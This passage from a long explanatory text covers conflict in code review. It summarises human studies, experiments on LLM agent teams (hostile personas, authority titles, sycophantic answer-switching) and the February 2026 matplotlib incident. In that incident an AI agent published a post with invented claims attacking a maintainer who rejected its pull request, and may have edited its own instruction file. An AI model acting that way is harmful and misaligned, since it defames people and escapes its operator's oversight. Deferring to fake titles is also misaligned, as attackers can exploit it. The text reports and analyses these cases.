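The number of rounds mattered most. In reviews with many rounds and a long reviewing time, the odds of frustration were 21 times those in a review that passed no threshold. If the author had also spent a long time, the odds were 45 times as high. But when both people spent a long time and finished in a few rounds, pushback was no more likely than usual. Authors apparently don't mind a lot of work if they learn early what it is. A reviewer who makes new demands in each of nine rounds keeps the author wondering what the reviewer really wants. Conflict could also cause the extra rounds, since people who are already quarrelling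 need more of them to finish.

These measures are better at ruling conflict out than at finding it. In the survey sample, they flagged every review in which the author reported interpersonal conflict, but nine out of ten of the reviews they flagged had none. The researchers suggest using them to prompt participants to talk in person or split up the change, and advise against reporting flagged reviews to managers. Searching for rude language would find a different set of conflicts. Qiu, Vasilescu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Detecting Interpersonal Conflict in Issues and Code Review* that a personal attack is toxic, but persistent nitpicking can be pushback without being toxic.

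Egelman and colleagues also showed reviews to developers who had taken no part in them. These developers tended to see frustration and excessive demands in the same kinds of reviews as the authors did. They had no position to defend, so their agreement suggests that many complaints of pushback had a basis in the reviewer's behavior, not just in the author's injured pride. Respondents also volunteered 210 reviews they considered bad, including 57 with excessive nitpicking and 45 with confrontational comments. The likely causes included the tone of comments, arguments about style, reviewers who did not know the code, and requests for changes without a reason, which leave the author to guess at one.

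### Seniority and identity

Fourteen of the 22 developers whom Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues interviewed mentioned hierarchy. Experienced developers usually have more authority in a review, and one interviewee simply took their advice because they knew more. Deferring like this avoids conflict but can lose information, because an experienced reviewer may be overconfident and out of date, while a newcomer who knows a better method may lack the standing or confidence to defend it. When two experienced developers conflict, they are more often competing over who is the better expert.

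Seniority also protects authors. At Google, authors two levels above entry level were 28% less likely to report conflict than entry-level authors. One respondent described a reviewer who kept making demands about code he did not know, even after the team had explained its practice. He stopped only when a more senior engineer stepped in.

*The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, a much larger study published by Google researchers in 2022, covers more than two million reviews of code by over 30,000 authors in the United States during the first half of 2019. After allowing for the size of the change, seniority, time at the company and several other factors, the researchers found that the odds of pushback were 21% higher for women than for men. Compared with white authors, the odds were 54% higher for Black authors, 42% higher for Asian authors and 15% higher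 for Hispanic or Latino authors. The odds for authors aged 60 or over were more than three times those for authors under 25.

The researchers expected reviewers to be harder on people who did not fit their stereotype of a programmer. The result for Asian engineers contradicts this, since the stereotype favours them. One explanation is that authors who speak English as a second language find it harder to explain their reasons and need more rounds. The researchers could not control for language or for the quality of the code. They also identified pushback from the length of reviews instead of asking authors about it, and in the earlier survey only about half of the longest reviews involved any of the feelings they were looking for. The study therefore shows differences in how drawn-out reviews are, which may have several causes besides prejudice. Even so, the researchers estimate that engineers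 who are not white men together spend an extra 1,050 hours a day answering comments.

### Criticising the code or the person

Harsh wording makes a hostile motive easier to believe. Gunawardena, Devine and colleagues (2022), in *Destructive Criticism in Software Code Review Impacts Inclusion*, asked 93 software practitioners to imagine receiving comments from real open-source reviews on two pieces of code. Each participant received one constructive and one destructive comment, randomly assigned to the two pieces. A destructive comment was vague and inconsiderate, such as "This is seriously obtuse", while a constructive one told the author specifically what to change.

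Participants rated the comments on a scale from −2 to 2. Constructive comments scored 1.34 for helping to improve the code, and destructive ones scored −0.47. For appropriateness, the scores were 1.35 and −1.25. The gap was smaller for whether the criticism was valid, at 1.41 and 0.43. On average, then, participants thought even the destructive criticism was somewhat valid, so they could accept that the code was bad and still resent the comment. Women judged the destructive comments less appropriate than men did, and were less motivated to keep working with the person who wrote them.

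The participants were reacting to imagined comments, and people may act differently at work. The experiment also can't separate the effects of tone and information, because the rude comments were the vague ones. Liu (2025), in *Managing by Feedback*, used real reviews to separate them. Some teams on GitHub let a program assign reviewers at random, so chance determines whether a developer gets a reviewer who tends to be insulting. Liu used a language model to classify comments. Asking what is wrong with someone for writing such bad code counted as toxic, while "This is bad code" counted as negative but not toxic. Liu then compared what developers did after being assigned different kinds of reviewer.

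In the month after toxic feedback, developers wrote 42.9% less new code for their team, and the code was of lower quality. They were also less likely to stay with their employer over the next two years. Respectful criticism had no comparable effect. This is the best evidence that the harm comes from attacking the person, because the study used random assignment and measured what developers did. However, a reviewer who often insults people may also be a bad reviewer in other ways, and the effects of those would be hard to separate from the effects of the insults.

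Liu's results also suggest that constructive comments have a drawback. Developers who received specific, actionable feedback rewrote 49.2% more lines of old code. They produced as much new code as before, but its quality fell, probably because the revisions took up their time. Even good advice creates work for the author, so a reviewer with several suggestions should consider which are worth that work.

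Nineteen of the 22 developers interviewed by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues brought up constructive feedback. They wanted reviewers to explain their reasons, preferably with an example, and to say exactly what to do. They also wanted reviewers to concentrate on the important problems and mention something good about the change. For the voucher change, the reviewer might write that the discount calculation is easy to follow, then point out the negative total and suggest setting the minimum to zero. The author then has little reason to question the reviewer's motives.

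### Workload and other pressures

Even a well-written comment can cause conflict if it arrives at a bad time. Sixteen of the 22 developers mentioned workload as a factor in conflict, and seven mentioned states such as stress, fatigue or mood. A tired author finds criticism harder to take and dreads the rework more. Large or complicated changes can also contribute because they are difficult to understand and discuss. Three developers also blamed having to either accept or reject a change, because that choice is too crude to express much of what reviewers think. An author whose change is rejected may not realise that the reviewer likes most of it.

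A later survey supports the emphasis on workload. *Constructive Code Review* (Wurzel Goncalves, Goncalves and Bacchelli, 2024) reports a survey of 154 developers at Adnovum, which works mostly on closed-source projects, and on open-source projects at Red Hat. Of these, 77% sometimes experienced interpersonal conflict in review, though mostly not often, and 64% found it a problem to some degree. By the developers' own reports, the most effective way to keep conflict constructive was to manage people's workload and reassign tasks to reduce their stress. Nobody has yet tested this by reducing the load on some teams and leaving others as they were.

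### How developers keep conflicts from escalating

Many of the strategies that developers described in the interviews keep an objection from turning into an accusation, some by preventing the objection itself. Teams agree on a design before anyone writes the code, so that the reviewer doesn't raise a basic doubt after three days of work. They also write down their conventions and let a program check indentation and similar matters, since an author is unlikely to see a personal motive in a program's corrections. Standards can also cause conflict, and some developers had colleagues who disliked having a common style imposed on them. Others suggested giving someone the job of checking whether the rules still made sense.

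Other strategies make it easier to guess the motive correctly. Developers ask why the reviewer wants a change before they respond, or leave the review software and talk in person. One team takes an angry colleague downstairs for a beer. People who review each other regularly also learn who is blunt with everyone and which arguments persuade whom. Even after a wrong guess, a break before answering can prevent the third step, replying to the supposed motive.

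If neither side concedes, developers look for a way to end the dispute without deciding who is the better programmer. They consult documentation or an expert, list the advantages of each solution, or vote. Some teams have rules for ties, such as preferring the simpler code or letting the author choose between two equally good solutions. A manager can also decide, and should explain why. The interviewees said these methods were useful, but the researchers did not compare how well they work. A vote may end an argument but leave a worse solution in the program, and some interviewees had worked in teams where the majority followed bad practices.

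### What a conflict leaves behind

A quarrel over one code change can weaken the review of many later ones. Fourteen of the 22 interviewees said that conflict had damaged collaboration. One described colleagues who avoided his objections by going to the team leader, who approved the code because it worked. Other developers stopped trusting reviews from a particular person, or chose reviewers they expected to be easier. At Google, some authors who had received pushback never sent code to the same reviewer again.

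But nine interviewees had seen conflict improve communication, and eight had learned something professionally from it. In the 2024 survey, 24% of developers said that conflicts had more good outcomes than bad. Developers were most successful at getting better and more maintainable code out of a conflict, but motivation and teamwork were most likely to suffer.

One gain is a new solution. The author and reviewer of the voucher change might argue over two designs and find a third that is better than either. That design is useful even if everyone forgets the argument, because it is in the program.

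A team that has quarrelled about indentation can avoid repeating the quarrel if it agrees on a rule and writes it down. A formatting tool can then apply the rule to everyone's code, including that of people who join years later and have never heard of the dispute.

The author who finds out about negative totals will write better code next month only if she remembers the lesson, or if the team keeps a note or a test to remind her. People also have to remember what they learn about each other. One developer said that colleagues who resolve a tension end up better off than before, because they understand each other better. They benefit from this only if they meet again and remember what happened. Memory can also make the next disagreement harder, as it did for the Google author who suspected that an old argument lay behind a bad review.

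## Do hostility and rank affect AI reviewers as they affect people?

An insult or a job title in the input could change an AI reviewer's verdict even if the model has no pride or rank to defend. Researchers can test for this effect by changing only those words and comparing the verdicts.

### Teams of unkind agents

*When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) gave teams of agents different personalities and measured their performance on three kinds of task, using four models from 2024 and 2025. In coding, three agents built a computer game in a shared file, with up to five rounds of planning, discussion and editing. In research, five agents developed an idea for a scientific study. In bargaining, a buyer and a seller negotiated the price of a household product. A language model counted the milestones that the coding and research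 teams reached, and the researchers counted how often buyers and sellers agreed on a price.

Some teams had no assigned personality. For others, the instructions described every agent as very unkind, uncooperative, selfish, distrustful, cold, harsh and unsympathetic. For still other teams, the instructions described a similar character in neutral terms, as direct, candid, independent-minded, sceptical of consensus and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy.

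The researchers sorted the agents' statements into questions, disagreements, suggestions and acknowledgements of someone else's contribution. In the coding teams, the unkind description raised disagreements from 2% of statements to 51% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from almost none to 45% for GPT-4o and 51% for Grok-3. DeepSeek V3.1 disagreed only a little more, but made many more suggestions. For all four models, acknowledgements fell to 7% or less.

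More disagreement did not always mean more rudeness. The share of Claude's coding messages with hostile language rose from 12% to 43%, and one agent called its teammate an "incompetent fool". GPT-4o disagreed almost as often as Claude but used no hostile language. An unkind GPT-4o agent would agree to look at a colleague's code while doubting that it met the required standard.

| Task and model | No personality | Unkind | Neutral wording |
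|---|---|---|---|
| Coding milestones: Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Coding milestones: GPT-4o | 11.1 | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| Coding milestones: Grok-3 | 14.2 | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| Coding milestones: DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| Research milestones: Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 |
| Research milestones: GPT-4o | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| Research milestones: Grok-3 | 17.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
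| Research milestones: DeepSeek V3.1 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Bargains agreed: Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 0% | 10% |
| Bargains agreed: GPT-4o | 37% | 1% | 16% |
| Bargains agreed: DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 0% | 7% |

In coding, only Grok-3 reached significantly fewer milestones when its agents were unkind. In research, three of the four models did much worse, with Claude again the exception, and GPT-4o reached two thirds fewer milestones. In bargaining, unkind agents almost never reached an agreement. The bargaining results exclude Grok-3 because its agents never agreed on a price under any instructions.

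Unkind GPT-4o bargainers still negotiated, moving away from their opening price in 90% of runs, compared with 95% for GPT-4o agents given no personality, but they almost never accepted an offer. Agents described as kind agreed more often than usual, at 71% for GPT-4o and 60% for Claude. Kindness made no significant difference to coding or research, perhaps because developers already train these models to be cooperative.

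### Why the code held up

Keluskar and colleagues attribute the difference to what each team had to produce. A program has to obey the rules of its programming language and meet its specification, however the agents writing it talk to each other. These constraints limit the possible results, so bad conversation does less damage. A research idea has no such constraints and depends on agents taking up one another's proposals, which they seldom did once they stopped acknowledging them. In bargaining, the format controls how an agent makes an offer but not whether it accepts one.

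This account is plausible, but the coding evidence for it is thin. The teams attempted only five coding tasks, and the estimates are imprecise. For GPT-4o, the 95% confidence interval runs from a slight improvement to a fall of about one and a half standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed real harm. The paper also reports DeepSeek's normal coding score inconsistently, as 10.7 in the main comparison and 12.1 in the comparison with neutral wording. A separate check found no significant drop in code quality, but GPT-4o's programs already scored 1 out of 5 when the agents had no assigned personality, and could not have scored lower.

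Formal rules also catch only some mistakes. A voucher calculation that produces a negative total can be valid code, so a test or an attentive reviewer has to catch the error. The reviewer's comments are ordinary prose, like the messages in the research task, and the decision to approve a change somewhat resembles a bargainer's decision to accept an offer. An agent with unkind instructions might therefore discuss a change at length and never approve it, even if the quality of the code did not suffer. Nobody has tested this, because the agents in the coding task were building a program together rather than reviewing one another's finished work.

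### Milder wording and a single hostile agent

The neutral description tests how much of the damage comes from words like "harsh" and "cold". For GPT-4o, most of it did. Its research milestones recovered from 3.5 to 8.9, and its share of successful bargains rose from 1% to 16%, though that was still less than half the normal rate. Grok-3 and DeepSeek recovered very little in research. Keluskar and colleagues conclude that loaded adjectives amplify the effect, and that the remaining effect varies by model.

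With the neutral wording, agents described as direct and sceptical of consensus hardly disagreed. GPT-4o and Grok-3 produced no open disagreement. For DeepSeek, disagreements made up 13% of the statements that were not acknowledgements, about the same as with unkind wording. Among people, direct objections made without much force seem most likely to help, but describing an agent as direct did not reliably produce them. An instruction to look for a specific fault might work better than a description of character, though the experiment did not test this.

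Every agent in the unkind teams had the same instructions, so each one both sent and received insults. The main experiment therefore can't show whether a team did worse because its agents received hostile messages or because they were told to be uncooperative. A smaller trial comes closer to separating these causes by placing one unkind agent in an otherwise ordinary team. On research tasks with GPT-4o, an ordinary team reached 10.5 milestones, compared with 9.7 when the unkind agent was in the lead position, 4.2 when it was second and 7.6 when it was third.

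With GPT-4o and Grok-3, an unkind agent did the least harm in the lead position, in both coding and research. The researchers therefore recommend using an unkind agent only as a lead critic with a limited role. DeepSeek's results don't support this, because its teams did best with the unkind agent third in coding and second in research. No team with one unkind agent beat the ordinary team in any of the six combinations of model and task. With Grok-3 in coding, one unkind agent in second position did more harm than a whole team of them. The researchers call the trial a pilot, and much of the variation in such irregular results may be due to chance.

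The comparison with people is also incomplete because these experiments measure how hostile language affects a team of agents only while it is still in their input. In Liu's study of programmers on GitHub, the harm from toxic feedback outlasted the review. An agent, however, starts its next task without the insult in its input unless someone saves the conversation.

### Job titles

Members of a human team may compete for rank, but in many AI systems developers assign it in advance, giving agents titles such as chief technology officer, supervisor or expert in the hope of better work. *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such titles also change who influences whom.

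Over 12 alternating turns, two agents discussed which of two pieces of writing was better. One was labelled "General Public", and the other had one of nine titles, including Judge, Leader and Expert. Their instructions were otherwise the same. The researchers chose a task with no definite right answer so that an agent would not change its mind merely because its partner was correct. They recorded the titled agent's first verdict and checked how often the General Public agent gave the same one, both before the titled agent had spoken and later in the discussion.

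With the model DeepSeek R1, agreement with an expert rose from 83% to 93% by the fourth turn on one set of 80 examples. With GPT-4o, it rose from 70% to 76%. Titles based on knowledge or respect, such as Specialist or Mentor, generally had more influence than titles based on formal position. Agreement between GPT-4o agents and a judge, for instance, fell from 86% to 85%. A titled agent did not have this influence when it rated both texts equally.

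A partner's arguments and its title can both change an agent's verdict, so the researchers ran a second experiment that held the arguments constant. They took conversations between two ordinary agents and changed only the second agent's label. With DeepSeek R1, two ordinary agents agreed in 94% of cases at the start and 99% by the fourth turn. When the second agent was an expert, agreement rose from 85% to 99%. The ordinary agent almost always came round to its partner's verdict, whether or not the partner had a title. The title changed the partner's own first verdict, which followed the ordinary agent's opening remarks less closely.

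Choi, Kwon and colleagues conclude that rank works more by making its holder stand firm against partners who give way easily than by making others defer. The second experiment supports the point about deference well, but the evidence that titled agents stand firm is weaker because the measure uses only their first verdict. Either way, an agent given the title of senior reviewer may pay less attention to an author's explanation, even though only a word in its instructions makes it senior.

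Other experiments do find deference. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that models are more likely to choose an answer when it carries a label such as "expert" or "team lead", whether the answer is right or wrong. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), models chose between two answers after seeing what friends, human experts or other language models had chosen. The experiments varied the source separately from whether its answer was correct, and human experts had more influence than other models. Unlike the discussions about writing, these tasks had correct answers, so deferring to a title could lead a model to the wrong one.

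The effect also appears in the scores that models give to programs, according to a 2025 study by Jiwon Moon and others that Choi, Kwon and colleagues cite. A reviewing agent might therefore rate the same voucher change more highly if its description mentions an expert author. People also defer to experienced colleagues, often with good reason, because experience usually brings knowledge. But a label in a prompt doesn't guarantee experience, since anyone can write "team lead", including an attacker. This is why *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* recommends giving an agent extra weight only if it has a record of being right on similar tasks.

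### Named peers and an agent's own answers

People tend to cling to a position they have taken. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested whether agents also favour their own earlier answers. Five copies of the same model answered a question. Each copy then received its own answer and one peer's, and answered again. The usual version of the test labelled the answers as the agent's own or the peer's, and the anonymous version left out these labels.

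They looked at cases in which the two answers differed and counted how often the agent switched to its peer's answer and how often it kept its own. Switching more often doesn't in itself show a bias, since the agent may have had doubts about its first answer. To separate doubt from bias, the researchers modelled an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. Seeing an answer adds to its weight, and the amount added can depend on whose answer it is. The gap between the chance of switching and the chance of keeping is then

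[(*b*ₚ − *b*ₒ) + (*w*ₚ − *w*ₒ)] / *T*

where *b*ₚ and *b*ₒ are the agent's existing weights for the peer's answer and its own, *w*ₚ and *w*ₒ are the amounts added because of who gave them, and *T* is the total weight after the update.

Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 4 on its own answer and 2 on its peer's. If each label adds 1, the weights become 5 and 3, and the agent keeps its answer five times out of eight. If the peer's label adds 4 instead, the weights become 5 and 6, and the agent switches slightly more than half the time. The starting weights are the same in both cases, so the change comes only from the peer's label.

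Anonymity makes the added amounts equal. Because the agents are copies of one model, any remaining differences in belief should cancel out on average, since an agent is as likely to hold answer A and face B as the reverse. The gap should therefore be close to zero without labels, and in most cases it was.

With labels, agents often switched to the peer's answer far more than they kept their own. On medical questions, Qwen-32B switched in 80% of disagreements and kept its own answer in 19%. Without labels, the figures were 51% and 49%. Across five models and four sets of questions, the labels pushed agents towards the peer in 18 of the 20 combinations. Both exceptions involved Mistral-7B, which favoured its own answers clearly on school arithmetic and very slightly on medicine.

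For most of these models, marking an answer as the agent's own made the agent more willing to abandon it. This is nearly the reverse of the human problem, in which the author of the voucher change may defend a mistake because she made it. An agent in her place may drop a correct calculation because a reviewer objected. That behavior is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with others more than their reasons justify. Calling it modesty would assume too much, since it disappears when two words are missing from the prompt.

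Removing the labels also helped with accuracy. On the medical questions, Qwen-32B agents gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one 64% less often, but replaced a wrong answer with a peer's right one only 15% less often. The models were small by current standards and the questions had short answers, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to long arguments about code. But Choi, Zhu and Li found similar effects in teams of different models, and the distortion grew over more rounds of debate. Separately, a judge can favour text written by its own model even without any label.

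### Flat teams and teams with a leader

A developer can give an agent real authority, not just a title, by letting it direct the others and make the decision. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) compared teams with and without such a leader. In flat teams of three, five or seven, the agents answered separately, read and revised their answers over several rounds, and took a majority vote. In hierarchical teams, a leader told three subordinates how to approach the question, or directed four subordinates through two managers. The leader then read their answers and decided alone, and could overrule all of them.

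The researchers tested four small models on questions about common sense, multi-step reasoning, social situations and implied hatred in online posts. Flat teams were more accurate than hierarchical teams in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task. With Qwen, for example, flat teams answered 85% of the common-sense questions correctly, and hierarchical teams 75%. The exception was Mistral on implied hatred, where hierarchical teams scored 41% and flat teams 36%.

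The size of the advantage is uncertain. Muralidharan and colleagues report an average of 5.26 percentage points, but the accuracies in their main table imply about 8. When they tested each task separately, the advantage was significant only for common sense and multi-step reasoning. They suggest that information gets lost or distorted as it passes through the leader.

The two kinds of team differed in who saw which answers, who set the approach and how the team decided, so the comparison doesn't show that rank itself does the harm, let alone that agents resent a boss. A vote among several small models may beat the judgement of one small model even if none of them has a title. A fairer test of rank would keep the voting and the flow of information the same and change only the titles.

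The same study gave some agents a human age, gender, ethnicity and occupation. These details were irrelevant to the questions, but they lowered accuracy slightly, by an average of 1.35 points in flat teams and 0.3 in hierarchical ones.

### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked a volunteer for rejecting its pull request. The volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, and describes the incident in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). An account called MJ Rathbun had submitted a small change to make the library faster. According to Willison (2026), the change addressed an issue marked as suitable for newcomers. The project required a human who could show that they understood any new code, because low-quality contributions from AI agents were taking up too much of the reviewers' time.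 Shambaugh closed the request, as he had others.

The agent then published a blog post about Shambaugh and linked to it from the closed request. It had looked through his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, and it presented invented details as facts. The post claimed that he felt threatened by the agent's code, and that he was insecure and protecting his "little fiefdom". Programmers do the same thing when they guess at a reviewer's motives and answer those instead of the objection. The stated reason for closing the request was a policy about who could contribute, so the agent had some grounds for complaining that nobody had judged the code on its merits, but none for its claims about Shambaugh's character.

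About a week later, an anonymous person came forward as the agent's operator in a statement that Shambaugh reproduces in another post on The Shamblog. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI agent act on its own from a user's computer, and the operator switched it between models from several companies. Its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the changes and blog often about its work. When it reported comments on its pull requests, the operator usually told it to answer them without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they had responded to the bad reception only by telling the agent to act more professionally.

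The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It included the description "scientific programming God" and instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not stand down when right. The main rule was not to be an asshole. The file contained no instructions to make personal attacks and none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safety training. The agent had permission to edit the file, and the operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared, so the agent may have written some of its own instructions.

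Outsiders cannot fully verify this account. Metodoviral's *Autonomous Agents and Online Harassment in the AI Era* notes that whoever posted the statement had access to the agent's GitHub account but did not reply to MIT Technology Review. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in MishTalk's *AI Bot Gets Mad at Human for Rejecting its Code*, called the bot "apparently autonomous". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* was more sceptical, pointing out that people had been behind much of the supposed AI activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Activity records on The Shamblog show that the attack came eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work, which would be hard for one person to keep up. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and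 a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

If the agent did act alone, its instructions are a likelier explanation for its post than wounded pride. It had been given a high rank and told to push back, and the post fits both. This is still a guess, because no one has run the same agent with different instructions to see whether it would accept the rejection. The effect on Shambaugh is much clearer. He had a real reputation at stake and spent hours that day defending it. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that about a quarter of commenters on the dispute sided with the agent.

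According to its personality file, the agent also started each session afresh, and its files were its memory. In a second post about the dispute, the agent listed what it had learned, including that it should fight back against discrimination. If it had copied that lesson into its files, the quarrel could have affected how it responded to the next reviewer, much as an old argument does between programmers. Instead, it published an apology within the same 59 hours and attacked nobody else, though it left the original post online.

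## Do AI reviewers tire?

The agent in the matplotlib dispute worked for 59 hours without a break. A person's code reviews get worse long before that point, though studies of reviewers rarely separate the effect of tiredness from the effects of the amount of code and the order in which people read it.

### How much code a person can review

The best-known limits on review size and speed come from a commercial study at Cisco. Smart Bear, which sold the review software that Cisco used, summarised the results in an article on CMCrossroads. Over ten months ending in 2006, 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code. They found far fewer defects per thousand lines in changes longer than 200 lines, and Smart Bear recommended 400 lines as the absolute maximum. They also found fewer defects when they read faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour.

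Smart Bear's advice to stop after an hour has weaker support. The company derived it from the other two limits, since a reviewer working at 400 lines an hour reaches the 400-line maximum in one hour. Its evidence for the effect of time itself was the general observation that concentration drops after 60 to 90 minutes. The study also counted the defects reviewers found, not those they missed, and long changes may contain more routine code with fewer defects to find.

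Later research examined defects discovered after the review. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), a study of Chromium OS, found that reviewers were more likely to miss a security defect when a change touched more directories. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites research that linked longer review queues with more missed bugs. A reviewer with a long queue may be tired, but may also be hurrying.

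### The last file on the list

Most review tools list the changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests to popular Java projects and found that files further down the list received fewer comments, even after controlling for the number of changed lines and whether the file was a test.

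They then ran an experiment in which 106 people reviewed a change of five short files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. They randomized which of the two defective files came first. One defect was in a shop's discount rule. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 got 10% off, but the code left out level 2. When this file came first, 34 of 56 participants found the defect. When it came last, 18 of 50 did, so the odds of finding it were 64% lower. Position made no reliable difference to whether participants found the other defect, a missing instruction that caused the program to overcharge for shipping. On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three quarters thought position had not affected whether they found the defects.

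Everyone in the experiment reviewed the same five files, so the amount of code cannot explain the difference. The whole change was also shorter than Smart Bear's 400-line limit. Participants may have lost concentration by the last file, run out of working memory or decided they had done enough. None of these studies measured tiredness separately, which would require giving the same change to rested reviewers and to reviewers who had already worked for hours.

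In ordinary projects, the order of files in a review seems to have only a small effect on the quality of the code. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) tracked which files from 330,343 pull requests were later involved in bug fixes. The share rose from 56.7% of files in first position to 61.5% of those in thirtieth. Some of this increase may come from the size of the pull requests, since only those with at least 30 files have a thirtieth. Size clearly affected where reviewers commented, as each extra file in a pull request cut the odds that any one file would receive a comment by about 8.7%.

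### Why a model can start afresh

A language model does not tire as a human reviewer does over a long day. Training sets the numbers inside the model, and ordinary use does not change them. Each answer depends on those numbers, the input and usually some random choice among likely words. If a team gives a model the voucher change as its first review of the day, then gives it the same input after a thousand other reviews, the model is as likely to find the negative total the second time as the first.

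In a long session, however, every file, test result and comment stays in the agent's input, which can grow as long as a book after a few hours. The model has not changed, but it has to find the relevant lines among everything else. The amount of material and its order therefore still cause problems, even though the model does not tire.

### What goes wrong in a long session

Models tend to do worse as the input grows, even when it is still fairly short. *RepoDebug* (2025) tested how well models debug code of different lengths, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's highest score fell from 51% on code of fewer than 500 tokens to 43% on code of 500 to 1,000 tokens, and its five other scores also fell.

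*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested newer models on code review and scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's reports that are correct with the share of defects it finds. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.847 on artificial samples and 0.066 on real pull requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.796 to 0.050, and GPT-5.4 mini from 0.753 to 0.038. The paper identifies the size of the change as the main predictor of accuracy, and Haiku did best on changes of 10 to 50 lines. The real changes were about 20 times larger than the artificial ones, but they also contained distracting formatting and interactions between files. Because the comparison by size pooled real and artificial samples, it cannot fully separate the effect of size from the effects of these other difficulties.

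A model can also miss the one passage that matters in a long input. In an example from *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025), a program failed on a test file of more than 3 megabytes. Given the task, the faulty program and the whole test file, a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, made only a superficial repair. Given a three-line test that caused the same failure, it fixed the program correctly. The paper calls this "lost in the middle", after 2023 experiments in which the models of the time used facts at the start and end of a long input better than those in between. Cutting the file to three lines changes both its length and the position of the important part, so the example is better evidence about volume than about order. Giving a current model Fregnan's five files in both orders would be a cleaner test.

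Early mistakes can also persist, because an agent's own comments become part of its input. If it wrongly writes that another file prevents negative totals, it will reread that claim at every later step, with nothing to mark it as false. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested models on reviews with several rounds of comments and revisions, and most became less accurate as the rounds went on. They stopped mentioning defects that nobody had fixed, and reported others as new after the author had fixed them. GPT-5.2 kept track best, so newer models may have less of this problem. A reviewer that reopens settled points creates extra rounds for a human author, and at Google extra rounds were the best sign of a frustrating review.

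### Rest, restarts and smaller changes

Rest helps tired reviewers, but overloaded reviewers need fewer reviews, which teams could often arrange by sharing the work more evenly. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) found that the busiest 20% of reviewers did 80% of the reviews. A program for recommending reviewers could reduce that share to 68% without losing expertise.

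Unlike rest, a shorter input can help a model. A team can shorten the input by starting a new session or dividing the change. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* recommends splitting large pull requests into single functions or blocks of changed lines.

Dividing a change can hide problems from the reviewer. If one file calculates the discount and another is supposed to catch negative totals, a model that receives only one of them cannot tell whether the two work together. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) notes that the changed lines alone are often too little for a useful review. It tested adding neighbouring code, structurally related code and similar code from elsewhere, and found that more context was not always better.

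Restarting an AI reviewer loses the reasons for earlier decisions. If a developer has explained that the shop deliberately lets vouchers cover the delivery charge, a new session without that explanation may raise the same objection again. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often such reasons matter. The researchers read 470 discussions of AI review comments that developers had not marked as resolved. In 112 of them, the developer replied that the design was intentional, while in 67 the comment was wrong. Many of these AI reviewers had probably never received the reasons, but a restart puts any reviewer in the same position.

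A team can keep the reasons by writing them down and including them in the next session. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Some developers found it useful to document what the team knew but had never written down. One warned that agents could treat old decisions in these notes as firm rules when nobody had meant them that way. The notes also have to be short, or the new session will begin with the same long input that the restart was meant to remove.

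### The people who read the results

Restarting a model does not help the people who have to read what it writes. Among developers in the survey who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived, 56% said review drained them more than it used to, while 24% disagreed. Oversized changes had become more common according to 60% and less common according to 13%. Developers were also more likely to say they now reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to.

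Most developers thought that using AI to review the extra code made their reviews better and faster. But those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, probably because overloaded people are more likely to look for help. More than half said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and more than half said the comments were too long or complicated at least half the time.

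AI seemed to make reviews somewhat less tense. Of the developers, 31% said that authors now took comments less personally, while 12% disagreed. One interviewee explained that a reviewer can blame the AI for the criticism, and the author can blame the AI for the code. But 62% felt that reviews offered fewer chances to mentor the author.

Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied what happened when maintainers on GitHub began using Copilot's AI reviewer. After adopting it, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests than those who had not yet adopted it, with about 14% more comments on each. Pull requests from human accounts rose at first and later fell below the comparison group's level, while those from automated accounts kept rising. Most of these automated accounts were simple programs that make routine updates,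 so AI agents do not explain the increase. Maintainers also chose when to adopt the reviewer, and some may have adopted it because they expected more work.

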